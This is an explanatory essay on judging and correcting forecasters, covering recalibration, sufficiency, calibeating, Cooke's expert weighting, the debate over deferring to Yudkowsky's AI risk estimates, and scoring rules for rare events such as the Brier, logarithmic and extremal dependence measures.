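The simplest way to take advice is to believe whatever the advisor believes. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives this idea a precise form. A listener treats a weather forecaster as an expert if, on learning that the forecaster gives rain a 60% chance, the listener does too, and would do the same for any other number. In symbols:

P(H | the advisor's probabilities are P′) = P′(H)

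Here P stands for the listener's probabilities, P′ for the forecaster's and H for any claim about the weather. Deferring in this way requires trusting both the forecaster's information and her judgement. Elga imagines a listener who has been secretly seeding the clouds. The forecaster doesn't know this, so the listener should adopt the probability she would give if she did. If she is drunk, her judgement is impaired, and telling her more facts won't help.

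Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable, because nobody would believe a forecaster who was confident it would rain eggplants. He leaves open how a listener should rate an advisor's competence. One way is to check the advisor's past forecasts on questions that have since been settled, where miscalibration is evidence of faulty judgement.

*Decision Analysis Expert Use* (Morris, 1974) treats the expert's opinion as data. The listener writes down what she knows about the expert, then uses Bayes' rule to update her own probability. The expert's number doesn't need to be right, just as a thermometer that always reads five degrees too high is as useful as an accurate one to somebody who knows about the error.

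When a forecaster gives a probability for a yes-or-no event, Bayes' rule multiplies the listener's prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the forecaster gives that probability when the event happens than when it doesn't. Forecaster A from the earlier example said 90% before 90% of the events and 27.5% of the non-events, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.275, or about 3.3. The base rate was 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by 3.3 gives odds of about 0.82 to 1, or a probability of 45%, which is how often events followed A's 90% forecasts.

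The two approaches can give very different answers even when the expert is calibrated. *Combining Expert Judgments*, which builds on Morris's framework, proves that for a continuous quantity the listener should multiply a calibrated expert's probabilities by her own and rescale the products to add up to one. For a yes-or-no event, the same arithmetic combines the listener's 20% and the expert's 60% into 27%. But *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion* (DeGroot, 1987) defines an expert as someone whose prediction the listener adopts unchanged, which would give 60%.

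DeGroot's expert already has all of the listener's relevant information, so multiplying would count that information twice. Multiplying makes sense if the expert's opinion is based on separate evidence.

### What A is worth after correction

Suppose that protection against each event costs 1 and an unprotected event costs 8. Protection is then worth buying when the probability exceeds 1/8, or 12.5%. Someone who takes A at face value buys protection on all 100 questions, because A never gives a probability below 30%, and pays 100. Someone who follows the calibrated forecaster B buys protection on the 50 questions that B puts at 30% and suffers 5 unprotected events on the others, which costs 50 + 40 = 90. Someone who recalibrates A buys protection on the 40 questions whose recalibrated probability is 45% and suffers 2 unprotected events among the 60 at 3.3%, which costs 40 + 16 = 56.

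Other costs give different totals:

| Cost of an unprotected event | Protect if the chance exceeds | A at face value | B | A recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 44 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 33% | 46 | 60 | 46 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 100 | 90 | 56 |
| 20 | 5% | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| 40 | 2.5% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Miscalibration does no harm when an unprotected event causes a loss of 3, because A's 90% and the true 45% are both above the threshold, and A's 30% and the true 3.3% are both below it. It matters only when the threshold lies between the stated probability and the true one.

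Recalibrated A never does worse than B in the table, and this would be true for any costs, because someone who saw only A's forecasts could imitate B's. Whenever A said 90%, the imitator would write 30% with probability 0.8 and 10% otherwise. Whenever A said 30%, she would write 30% with probability 0.3 and 10% otherwise. On average she would write 30% on 0.8 × 40 + 0.3 × 60 = 50 questions, and 0.8 × 18 + 0.3 × 2 = 15 of them would turn out yes, as in B's record. The imitation only adds random noise to A's forecasts, so it cannot be more useful than the forecasts themselves.

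Statisticians say that A is sufficient for B. Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg applied this idea to comparing forecasters in the early 1980s. DeGroot explains that if one calibrated expert is sufficient for another, anyone who can consult only one of them should choose the first, whatever the decision. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extends the definition to miscalibrated forecasters and warns that raw scores may rank two of them wrongly even when one is sufficient for the other. For example, A is sufficient for B but has a worse raw Brier score, 0.242 against 0.150.

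Often neither of two forecasters is sufficient for the other. Suppose forecaster E gives 100% to ten questions, all of which turn out yes, and 11% to the other 90, of which ten do. Forecaster F gives 0% to 50 questions, none of which turn out yes, and 40% to the other 50, of which 20 do. E is better at identifying events that are sure to happen, and F is better at ruling events out. Suppose also that protecting against an event costs 1. If an unprotected event costs 8, the total cost is 90 using E's forecasts and 50 using F's. If it costs 2, the totals are 30 and 40. E has the higher discrimination term (0.071 against 0.040), but someone who faces large losses should prefer F.

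Even if one expert is sufficient for another, the second may be worth consulting too. DeGroot describes two imprecise experts whose forecasts together predict the event perfectly.

### Correcting a short record

A's correction is an estimate. If 18 of 40 events happened, the true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 62%, and if 2 of 60 did, from about 0.4% to 11.5%. Someone who takes precautions when the risk exceeds 12.5% would make the same decisions anywhere in those ranges, but a shorter record would leave more doubt.

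One remedy is to correct only part of the way, by counting the forecaster's stated probability as ten past questions and averaging it with the real record. If the listener has seen only four of A's 90% forecasts and two of the events happened, she gets (9 + 2)/14 = 79%. With the full 40 forecasts and 18 events she gets (9 + 18)/50 = 54%, and with 400 forecasts and 180 events she would get 46%. The choice of ten is a judgement about how well calibrated such forecasters usually are, and a listener with reason to distrust A could use a smaller number.

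Many experts give ranges instead of probabilities, and their ranges are often too narrow. *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence* (Clemen and Lichtendahl, 2002) proposes a Bayesian model that estimates and corrects this overconfidence. *Calibrating sufficiently* (Tasche, 2021) recommends checking that the corrected forecasts rank in the same order as the originals, to avoid losing information in the correction.

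### When the new events are rarer

A's 90% forecasts corresponded to a 45% chance on questions where a fifth of the events happened, but they would correspond to a different chance in a set of rarer events. If A's likelihood ratios stay the same, the listener should multiply them by the new starting odds. The likelihood ratio for A's 90% forecasts is about 3.3, so with a base rate of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, a 90% forecast from A implies only about a 3% chance.

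| Statement | Likelihood ratio | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A says 90% | 3.3 | 77% | 45% | 3.2% |
| A says 30% | 0.14 | 12% | 3.3% | 0.14% |
| B says 30% | 1.7 | 63% | 30% | 1.7% |
| B says 10% | 0.44 | 31% | 10% | 0.45% |

Someone who applied the old correction to the new questions would believe 45% instead of 3.2%, which is about 14 times too high. Even B, who was perfectly calibrated on the old questions, would be far too high on the new ones, where events B gave a 30% chance would happen only 1.7% of the time.

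These figures assume that the likelihood ratio carries over, meaning A would again say 90% before 90% of the events and 27.5% of the non-events. That is plausible if A reacts to the same signs in the same way however common the events are, but wrong if A adjusts to the base rate. A forecaster who knows that the event happens in only one case in 100 should hardly ever say 90%, so when she does, she has probably seen much stronger evidence.

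Dividing A's stated odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds A seems to have had before looking at the evidence. A 90% forecast is odds of 9 to 1, and dividing by 3.3 gives about 2.75 to 1, or 73%. The same calculation for A's 30% forecasts gives 76%. So A seems to read the evidence properly but to start by assuming that about three-quarters of events happen, when only a fifth do.

If A made the same assumption about the rare events, a 90% forecast would mean about 3%. If A recognised that they were rare but still overstated the starting odds elevenfold, A would begin at 10%. Moving from 10% to 90% would take a likelihood ratio of 81, and the forecast should again be read as 45%. A listener can therefore learn a lot by asking forecasters what probability they would have given before considering the specific evidence. If they can't say, she can check whether their average forecast falls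 on sets of questions where events are rarer.

### Correcting forecasts as they arrive

The calculations so far used the whole record in hindsight. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) shows how to correct a forecaster as the outcomes come in. The method replaces each stated probability with the share of events that have happened so far when the forecaster gave that probability. If A has said 90% ten times and four of the events happened, the listener reads the eleventh 90% as 40%.

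In the long run, the listener's Brier score is no worse than the forecaster's score minus the miscalibration term. For A, that bound is 0.242 − 0.124 = 0.118. The listener has removed the calibration error but kept the discrimination, which Foster and Hart call calibeating. They argue that calibration is a poor test of expertise, since a forecaster can always make her calibration error as small as she likes. The evidence of expertise is in how she sorts events into groups.

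The listener's forecasts are less accurate while she is still learning the correction. Suppose that A's questions settle one at a time, that events follow A's two statements 45% and 3.3% of the time, and that the listener starts with an estimate of 50% for each statement. Her average score over 100 questions would be about 0.133, which is worse than the 0.118 she would get if she knew the frequencies from the start but still better than B's 0.150. The extra error for each statement is inversely proportional to the number of outcomes seen, so the method requires that the forecaster keep using the same few numbers and that questions settle before the next forecasts are due.

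The method also works best if the forecaster's statements keep the same meaning over time, because the guarantee compares the listener with a single correction for the whole period. If events followed A's 90% forecasts 80% of the time in the first half of the record and 10% in the second, the guarantee would only ensure that the listener scored as well as if she had read every one of them as 45%. She could give recent outcomes more weight, but her estimates would then be noisier. The method suits daily weather forecasts well, but the 2022 tournament on existential risk produced only four settled AI questions in three years, which is far too few.

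Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, examine whether the guarantee holds for proper scores other than the Brier score. A proper score rewards forecasters for stating the true probability. They find that a forecaster who is calibrated under the Brier score is calibrated under every bounded proper score, but that calibeating does not always carry over. The simple running average works for scores whose penalties change gradually with the forecast, but not for all bounded scores.

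This exception matters in practice because every decision has its own scoring rule. For someone who buys protection when the forecast exceeds 12.5%, the loss jumps at that threshold. Foster and Hart recommend a stronger procedure for such cases, which tracks outcomes for every combination of the original forecast and the corrected one. A listener who follows it can safely ignore the original forecaster, whatever loss the listener faces, as long as that loss is bounded. These results don't cover the logarithmic score, whose penalty can be infinite, but Foster and Hart have a modified running average for it.

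### Giving the forecaster no weight

The opposite policy is to listen only to people who are already calibrated. Roger Cooke's classical model, which risk analysts use to combine expert opinions on subjects such as nuclear safety, takes this approach. The analyst first asks each expert to estimate quantities whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, the expert gives a low value they think has a 5% chance of being too high, a middle estimate, and a high value they think has a 5% chance of being too low. If the expert is calibrated, about 90% of the true values will fall between the low and high values.

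The analyst then calculates the probability that a calibrated expert would do at least as badly as this one. Suppose two experts each answer 20 questions. The first expert's ranges contain 17 of the true values, with two below and one above, which gives a probability of 0.83. The second expert's ranges contain only ten, with five below and five above, which gives 0.00014. The analyst multiplies each probability by a score for how narrow the expert's ranges are to get the expert's weight. The second expert's ranges would have to score about 6,000 times higher for narrowness for the two experts to get the same weight. The model usually also has a cutoff below which an expert gets no weight.

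A version of this test for yes-or-no questions would exclude A. If a calibrated forecaster said 90% on 40 occasions, the event would almost never happen on only 18 of them. The test would give B all the weight, and a listener in the protection example would pay 90 instead of 56.

There are still good reasons for Cooke's policy. He argues that a study is not meant to teach the experts, so the analyst wants people who do not need to learn from its results. Many studies also have only ten or so test questions, which is enough to identify a badly calibrated expert but rarely enough to estimate a correction. Experts who expect the analyst to adjust their numbers may also change them in advance, which would make the adjustment wrong. Weighting experts by their calibration instead gives them a reason to say what they believe.

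Cooke's measure of narrowness also needs the calibration test, because narrow ranges, like sharp forecasts, are informative only if they contain the truth as often as the expert claims.

The choice between A and B depends mainly on the length of A's record. With 100 settled questions of the same kind, discarding A would waste useful information. With only ten, four of which A put at 90%, the listener would hardly know whether to read A's next 90% as 25% or 75%, so B would be the safer choice.

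### Which errors stay the same

A correction helps only if the forecaster keeps making the same mistake. In *Bias, Information, Noise* (2021), Ville Satopää and colleagues model three influences on a forecast: how much the forecaster knows about the outcome, a constant tendency to go too high or too low (bias), and random variation unrelated to the outcome (noise). They fitted the model to data from the IARPA tournament and found that training, teamwork and the selection of talented forecasters all improved accuracy. Much of the improvement came from reducing noise.

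Bias is the easiest error to correct. A's stated odds were 11 times too high in the 90% group and about 12 times too high in the 30% group, so a listener could divide all of A's odds by about 11.5 and come close to the truth. The listener could also apply this rule to probabilities A had not used before, such as 60%.

A noisy forecaster shows a different pattern, in which her high forecasts are too high and her low ones too low. For example, events might happen 45% of the time when she says 90% and 12% of the time when she says 5%. The listener should therefore move all her forecasts towards the middle, by an amount that depends on how noisy they are. The noise may change if she joins a team or spends more time on each question. The listener can estimate it by asking her the same question twice, some weeks apart, when nothing relevant has happened in between. Averaging several people's forecasts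 reduces noise, so a correction that fits individuals will be too strong for their average.

If a forecaster has no information and gives the same number whether or not the event happens, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the listener should keep her own probability.

Even bias can change, because forecasters learn, as the machine learning researchers in Jacob Steinhardt's contests did. Benjamin Todd corrected two mistakes at the end of 2025, so someone who raised his 2026 forecasts to offset his 2025 errors would probably have overcorrected. His rule for lengthening company leaders' timelines also corrects for bias, and it would fail if the leaders became more cautious.

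### The dispute over Eliezer Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and he and Nick Bostrom did more than anyone else to develop the idea that AI might destroy humanity. By 2022 Yudkowsky was saying this was virtually certain. Garfinkel (2022) argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time.

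Garfinkel's clearest evidence is two failed predictions. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that powerful nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI more capable than humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel's other examples are more disputable. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky expected a small group with little computing power to make a sudden breakthrough, but progress since then has depended on huge amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel also thinks Yudkowsky was too confident in his early arguments for AI risk, which had important gaps.

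Richard Ngo, an AI researcher replying to the post, agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident but proposed correcting for that and then giving the corrected view significant weight. Garfinkel's recommendation resembles Cooke's policy, and Ngo's resembles recalibration.

Recalibrating Yudkowsky's forecasts would require a record that neither he nor Garfinkel had. Garfinkel said he had cherry-picked the failures, and he later accepted that his post did too little to support its main claim. A list of failures shows that Yudkowsky has raised false alarms, but a likelihood ratio also requires the number of real dangers he warned about and the number of harmless technologies he did not warn about. The list also gives no stated probability for most of the predictions.

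Elga recommends that people rate an advisor while setting aside their own reasoning about the disputed question. He imagines two people who are equally good at judging horse races and disagree about who won. If each took the disagreement alone as evidence that the other was the worse judge, then after enough disagreements each would become confident of being the better judge without ever checking a result. By this standard, readers can use the failed predictions about nanotechnology and the early AI project to rate the forecaster, but not Garfinkel's view that the arguments for AI risk had gaps, because that view is part of the dispute.

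Ngo suggested treating Yudkowsky as perhaps twice as confident as he should be, so that 90% becomes 45%. But for more extreme probabilities, the result depends heavily on the method of correction. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, replied that people had told him Yudkowsky's probability of doom was about 99.99%, though he later acknowledged that this might not be right. Halving that gives 50%, while dividing the odds by 11.5, as for A, gives 99.9%. Both are reasonable ways to correct overconfidence, and only a long record of settled questions could show which is right.

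The choice can have large practical effects. Shah's example is work on preventing biological catastrophes, which protects the long-term future only if AI doesn't kill everyone first. At a 99.99% chance of doom from AI, that work is worth a ten-thousandth of what it would otherwise be. At 99.9% it is worth a thousandth, and at 50% half. Ngo replied that people should divide their resources among several worldviews, each of which recommends its own plans, instead of plugging an advisor's probability into a single calculation. The exact probability would then matter less. Shah agreed that this was reasonable, but pointed out that the weights would still matter, since lowering someone's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 moves a fifth of the resources.

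Ngo's strongest point is that Yudkowsky showed good discrimination by taking AI seriously long before most people did. Many researchers later moved towards his position. Ngo thinks this ability to identify important ideas matters more than well-calibrated probabilities, and that people who work on new subjects will have mixed records. Garfinkel answers that the first person to take an idea seriously is not necessarily the best judge of whether it is true, because someone can be early by being too confident. Counting the other technologies that Yudkowsky raised alarms about would help to settle this. There is at least one, nanotechnology, but whether he is right about AI is still unknown, so the record is too short to support a likelihood ratio.

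Without that record, a listener should treat Yudkowsky's near-certainty as modest evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 2% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050. If Yudkowsky's near-certainty were as informative as A's 90%, with a likelihood ratio of 3.3, someone who started from that 2% would move to about 6%. Even 6% might be too high, because many of those experts have read Yudkowsky and may already have accounted for his views.

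## Scoring forecasts of rare events

The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a 2% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, and some sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about 0.1%. Ordinary scores hardly differ between such forecasters because the terms of Murphy's formula shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and one or two events can determine which forecaster looks better.

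### Murphy's terms at low base rates

Discrimination also can't exceed the uncertainty term, b(1 − b), because a recalibrated Brier score can't fall below zero. That limit is 0.16 at a base rate of 20% and 0.0099 at 1%. At 1%, even someone who identified every event in advance would have a discrimination term less than a quarter of forecaster A's 0.042.

The Brier penalty for underestimating a risk shrinks even faster as events become rarer. Suppose events happen 1% of the time and a forecaster always says 0.1%. Her miscalibration adds (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008, to her expected Brier score, making it less than 1% worse than if she had stated the true rate.

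| True rate | Largest possible discrimination | Cost of stating a tenth of the true rate | Cost of stating ten times the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.0020 | 0.2025 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.00008 | 0.0081 |
| 0.1% | 0.0010 | 0.0000008 | 0.00008 |

Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for overestimating a rare event's probability tenfold is a hundred times the penalty for underestimating it tenfold. Forecasters still get their best expected score by stating what they believe, but when an event is rare, ignoring the risk barely worsens that score.

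Luck easily hides such small differences. If 100 questions each have a 1% chance of turning out yes, there is a 37% chance that none will. In that case, a forecaster who says 0.1% scores better than one who correctly says 1% by 0.0001. If exactly one event happens, the correct forecaster scores better by 0.00008.

Meteorologists met a version of this problem in 1884, when John Finley reported that 96.6% of his tornado forecasts were right. The statistician David Stephenson notes that Finley's contemporary Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting no tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. Tornadoes followed 28 of Finley's 100 warnings and 23 of his 2,703 other forecasts. If his warnings count as 100% and his other forecasts as 0%, his Brier score is 0.034, against 0.018 for always saying 0%. But a tornado was 33 times as likely after a warning as after no warning. Recalibrating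 his forecasts to the observed rates of 28% and 0.9% would have lowered his score to 0.015, better than the 0.018 for always stating the base rate. His discrimination term was only 0.0025, compared with A's 0.042, but that is 14% of the largest value possible for such rare events.

People's stated probabilities for rare events also depend on how the question is asked. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of its 2022 tournament results pointed out that the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of a percentage. An institute employee, speaking personally, thought the effect was probably smaller for the tournament's participants and added that researchers have hardly studied forecasts of low probabilities. If the true risk were 1%, dividing a 1% forecast by a million would worsen the expected Brier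 score by only 0.0001.

### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Lower is better, although some sites use versions in which higher is better. A 1% forecast scores −ln 0.01 = 4.61 if the event happens and −ln 0.99 = 0.01 if it doesn't. The table compares the logarithmic score with the Brier score for events whose true probability is 1%.

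| Stated probability | Brier score if the event happens | Logarithmic score if the event happens | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.810 | 2.30 | 0.0180 | 0.127 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 4.61 | 0.0099 | 0.056 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 | 0.0100 | 0.070 |
| 0.01% | 0.9998 | 9.21 | 0.0100 | 0.092 |
| 0% | 1 | Infinite | 0.0100 | Infinite |

If an event's true probability is 1%, forecasting 0.1% instead of 1% makes the expected logarithmic score 25% worse but the expected Brier score less than 1% worse. The Brier score can't exceed 1, so if a catastrophe happens, someone who forecast 0% is penalized only slightly more than someone who forecast 1%. The logarithmic score has no upper limit, and each tenfold cut in the forecast adds another 2.3 to the penalty if the event happens.

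The logarithmic score also measures how strongly the outcomes favor one forecaster over another. If two people forecast the same independent questions, the difference between their total scores is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities their forecasts gave to the outcomes. In the earlier example of ten independent benchmark questions, the optimist's total is 9.8 lower than the pessimist's, so the evidence favors the pessimist by about 18,000 to 1.

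In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) use the Neyman–Pearson lemma to explain why special scores for extreme events may not help. The lemma implies that if one of two forecasts is exactly right, a test based on the ratio of their probabilities detects this at least as often as any other test with the same rate of false positives. In their simulations, tests using the ordinary logarithmic score were much better at detecting the correct forecast in the far tail than tests using scores designed to emphasise the tail, so a specialised score can't make up for a shortage of events.

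A drawback of the unlimited penalty is that anyone who says 0% once and is wrong gets an infinitely bad overall score, however good her other forecasts are. A tournament could prohibit forecasts below 0.1%, but then it couldn't reward forecasters who can tell a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-a-million risk.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose one forecaster gives 1% to every question in a set and another gives 0.1%. Each "no" shifts the evidence towards the 0.1% forecaster by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, so it takes about 330 independent questions without an event to favour that forecaster by 20 to 1. A single event would shift the evidence towards the 1% forecaster by a factor of ten, and it would take about 250 more questions without an event to offset that.

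| Forecasts compared | Independent questions without an event needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|
| 10% and 1% | About 31 |
| 1% and 0.1% | About 330 |
| 0.1% and 0.01% | About 3,300 |

The 2022 tournament on existential risk had 172 questions. If the questions were independent, one forecaster gave every event a 1% chance, another gave every event 0.1%, and none happened, the evidence would favour the second forecaster by less than 5 to 1. Correlated questions would provide less evidence.

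Designers of forecasting benchmarks have good reason to avoid rare events. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* lists a non-extreme base rate among the main qualities of a good question, because forecasts that cluster near 0% or 100% provide little information. About 29% of its 1,499 questions resolved yes. A high rank on such a benchmark is therefore little evidence that a forecaster can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

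People who never expect anything to happen can build up excellent records. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere imagines a world with a 2% yearly chance of a pandemic or other large catastrophe, so one takes 50 years on average to arrive. By then, he writes, those who said 2% will have a worse record than those who said roughly 0%.

Until a catastrophe happens, a forecaster who always says 0% scores better than one who gives the true probability. If the chance is 2% each year and the first catastrophe comes in year 50, the forecaster who always said 2% has a total Brier score of 0.0196 after 49 quiet years, and the one who always said 0% has a perfect zero. After the catastrophe the totals are 0.98 and 1.00, which puts the first forecaster narrowly ahead. The logarithmic score would give the second an infinite penalty. Under either score, there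 is a better than even chance that the forecaster who said 0% will still be ahead after 34 years.

The no-change algorithm in the 2022 tournament benefited from the same effect. Sempere also suspects that forecasters who train on short questions learn that things change more slowly than people expect, which could make their forecasts over longer periods less accurate.

### Survival to 2100

In the 2022 tournament, the median domain expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. If humanity survives past 2100, the outcome will favour the superforecasters by 0.9962/0.97, or 1.03 to 1. Someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right would raise their probability that the superforecasters were right from 50% to 50.7%.

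The Brier scores would give a very different impression, with the experts scoring 0.0009 and the superforecasters 0.000014, more than 60 times better. But both scores are tiny, and the ratio between them is almost no evidence of which group assessed the risk correctly. The evidence would favour the superforecasters by 20 to 1 only after about 112 independent questions like this one, all with the same answer.

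Extinction would be much stronger evidence, favouring the experts by about 8 to 1 (0.03/0.0038), but nobody would be left to score it. A forecaster who cared only about her score would say 0%, because she could never be penalised for being wrong. Sempere describes a similar problem with questions about whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth. Forecasters have a reason to say no, because a prize is worth less if everyone becomes rich.

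### Judging only the events that happened

Because years without a disaster provide little evidence of skill, people may judge forecasters only by whether they predicted the disasters that happened. Lerch and colleagues describe how the public attributed superior ability to economists who had predicted the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, a court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison over the failure to warn the public. An appeals court later acquitted the scientists.

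If people check forecasts only after catastrophes, always predicting a catastrophe becomes a worthwhile strategy. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the same problem in shops, where managers ask how good the sales forecast was on days when strawberries sell out by midday. Sales on those days tend to be higher than forecast, even if the forecasts are well calibrated over all days.

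Suppose a tournament of yes-or-no questions gives ten times the weight to those on which a catastrophe happened. A forecaster who believes the risk is 1% then gets her best expected score by exaggerating it to 10/(10 + 99), or 9.2%. If the tournament ignores every question on which no catastrophe happened, her best forecast is 100%.

Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the effect by simulating 10,000 outcomes, each made up of a part that a forecaster could know in advance and a larger random part. The perfect forecaster knew the first part. A second forecaster always predicted the long-run average, and a third, whom they call the extremist, added 2.5 to the perfect forecast.

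| Forecaster | Average squared error, all outcomes | Average squared error, largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the largest outcomes. An outcome of 3 usually occurs when the part forecasters can know in advance is fairly high and luck adds a lot more. Before such outcomes, the perfect forecast averages 1 and the extremist's averages 3.5, so the extremist looks much closer. This advantage is largest when luck matters a lot, and it disappears in the simulations when forecasters can know most of the outcome in advance.

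Sorting questions by forecast avoids this bias. An analyst who checks every question a forecaster put at 90% will find the forecaster's false alarms as well as her successes. Likelihood ratios and the AUC sort questions by outcome, but they also avoid the bias because they compare forecasts made before events with forecasts made before non-events. A forecaster who gives 90% to every question has a likelihood ratio of 1, no matter how many of the events happen.

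For forecasts of quantities, such as the annual cost of cybercrime, Lerch and colleagues recommend weighted scores that emphasise large values without rewarding exaggeration. In the simulation, these scores return the perfect forecaster to first place. But Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues argue in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of extremes using continuous ranked probability score distributions* that weighted scores have undesirable properties that cannot be removed.

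### When a bold prediction comes true

Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang's *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) argues that an accurate prediction of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. They supported this with a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists. The survey data covered three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*. The forecasters who had succeeded by going against the consensus were the worst overall. One of them, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation and credited a visit to a manufacturer that couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the two previous periods he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

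According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang's explanation is that people who consider all the evidence seldom predict extreme outcomes, because these are rare. People who overreact to a few signals predict them more often, and so are right about them more often.

Suppose that an economic shock happens in 4% of quarters, and that 20 of 100 forecasters are reckless. Each reckless forecaster predicts a shock in 25% of quarters, chosen at random, and so correctly predicts one in 1% of quarters. The 80 careful forecasters predict a shock only when they have good evidence, which happens in 0.2% of quarters. They are right half the time, so each correctly predicts a shock in 0.1% of quarters. A forecaster who has just predicted a shock correctly has a 71% chance of being reckless, up from 20%. After two correct predictions, the chance is 96%.

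This result depends on how often good evidence is available. If careful forecasters had good evidence in 4% of periods instead of 0.2%, a correct call would reduce the probability that the forecaster was reckless from 20% to 11%. Denrell and Fang's conclusion is therefore more convincing for inflation, which is hard to predict, than for events preceded by clear evidence.

AI's progress in mathematics provides a test. Todd reports that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict it. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

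On this one question, Schmidt was right and Marcus was badly wrong. Todd gives no probability for either, but if Schmidt had meant 50% and Marcus 1%, the outcome would favour Schmidt by 50 to 1. People are discussing Schmidt's forecast only because it came true, so judging his general ability would require a dated list of his other AI predictions, including the ones that failed.

Luck may not be the whole explanation. If Schmidt had good reasons for rejecting Todd's assumption that AI would find new ideas much harder than problems with known answers, he may have seen something that others missed. But if he expects dramatic progress on every subject, he would have made the same prediction without such reasons. His success makes his record worth checking, but until someone does, it is only weak evidence for his next bold prediction.

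### Measures that meteorologists use instead

Meteorologists often score warnings of rare events as yes-or-no forecasts. They count hits, false alarms, misses and the occasions when they correctly gave no warning, and use these counts to calculate the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F. Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008) show in *The extreme dependency score* that, as events become rarer, many common measures based on these counts tend to 0 or 1 for almost any realistic forecasting system, good or bad. They add that the Brier score of a calibrated forecaster also tends to 0, which makes it uninformative.

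Measuring how fast the hit rate falls as the event becomes more extreme can reveal differences in skill that the usual scores hide. One example uses 6,266 forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland, with the warning threshold set so that the number of warnings always equalled the number of events. For heavy rain, each tenfold drop in the base rate cut the hit rate by about 38% for the UK Met Office's forecasts and by about 67% for a simple method that assumed the next six hours would be like the last six. It would cut the hit rate of random warnings by 90%.

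Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, turned this idea into an improved measure, the extremal dependence index:

EDI = (ln F − ln H) / (ln F + ln H)

The extremal dependence index runs from −1 to 1, and random warnings score 0. In one example, a system warns of 55 out of 100 events and raises 45 false alarms on 900 occasions without an event, so its hit rate is 0.55, its false alarm rate is 0.05 and its index is 0.67. If events become three times as common and both rates stay the same, the index stays at 0.67, whereas the extreme dependency score, proposed in 2008, falls from 0.59 to 0.34. The symmetric version of the index also gives the same result if the analyst swaps the labels "event" and "non-event".

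Ferro and Stephenson recommend adjusting forecasts so that there are as many warnings as events before calculating the extremal dependence index. Finley's tornado warnings score 0.72 on the index, but he issued 100 warnings for 51 tornadoes, so the score is only a rough guide to his skill.

These measures can't be calculated if no events occur, because the hit rate is then zero divided by zero. With one event, the hit rate is either 0% or 100%, so the index is 1 if the forecaster caught the event and falls to −1 if she missed it. The symmetric index is undefined if any of the four counts is zero. Ferro and Stephenson's formula for the margin of error gives an index of 0.67 a 95% range of about 0.34 to 0.99 after ten events, compared with 0.56 to 0.77 after 100.

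Ferro (2007), in *Verification for deterministic forecasts of rare, binary events*, uses more common events to estimate how well forecasts predict rare ones. For rain forecasts, the analyst measures how the hit rate falls as rain gets heavier, then extends the curve to storms too rare to have a useful record. The method assumes that the pattern continues, and Ferro advises checking that assumption against what is known about the physical processes.

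An analyst could try this with AI incidents, starting with cyberattacks that cost $1 million and moving up to those that cost $1 billion. But forecasters would need to have issued warnings for many incidents of each size, and they haven't. The assumption would also be harder to defend than for rain, because heavy rain and extreme rain come from similar storms, while an AI system that kills a tenth of the world's population might do so in a way that has no smaller version.

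## Judging forecasts that cannot be scored in time

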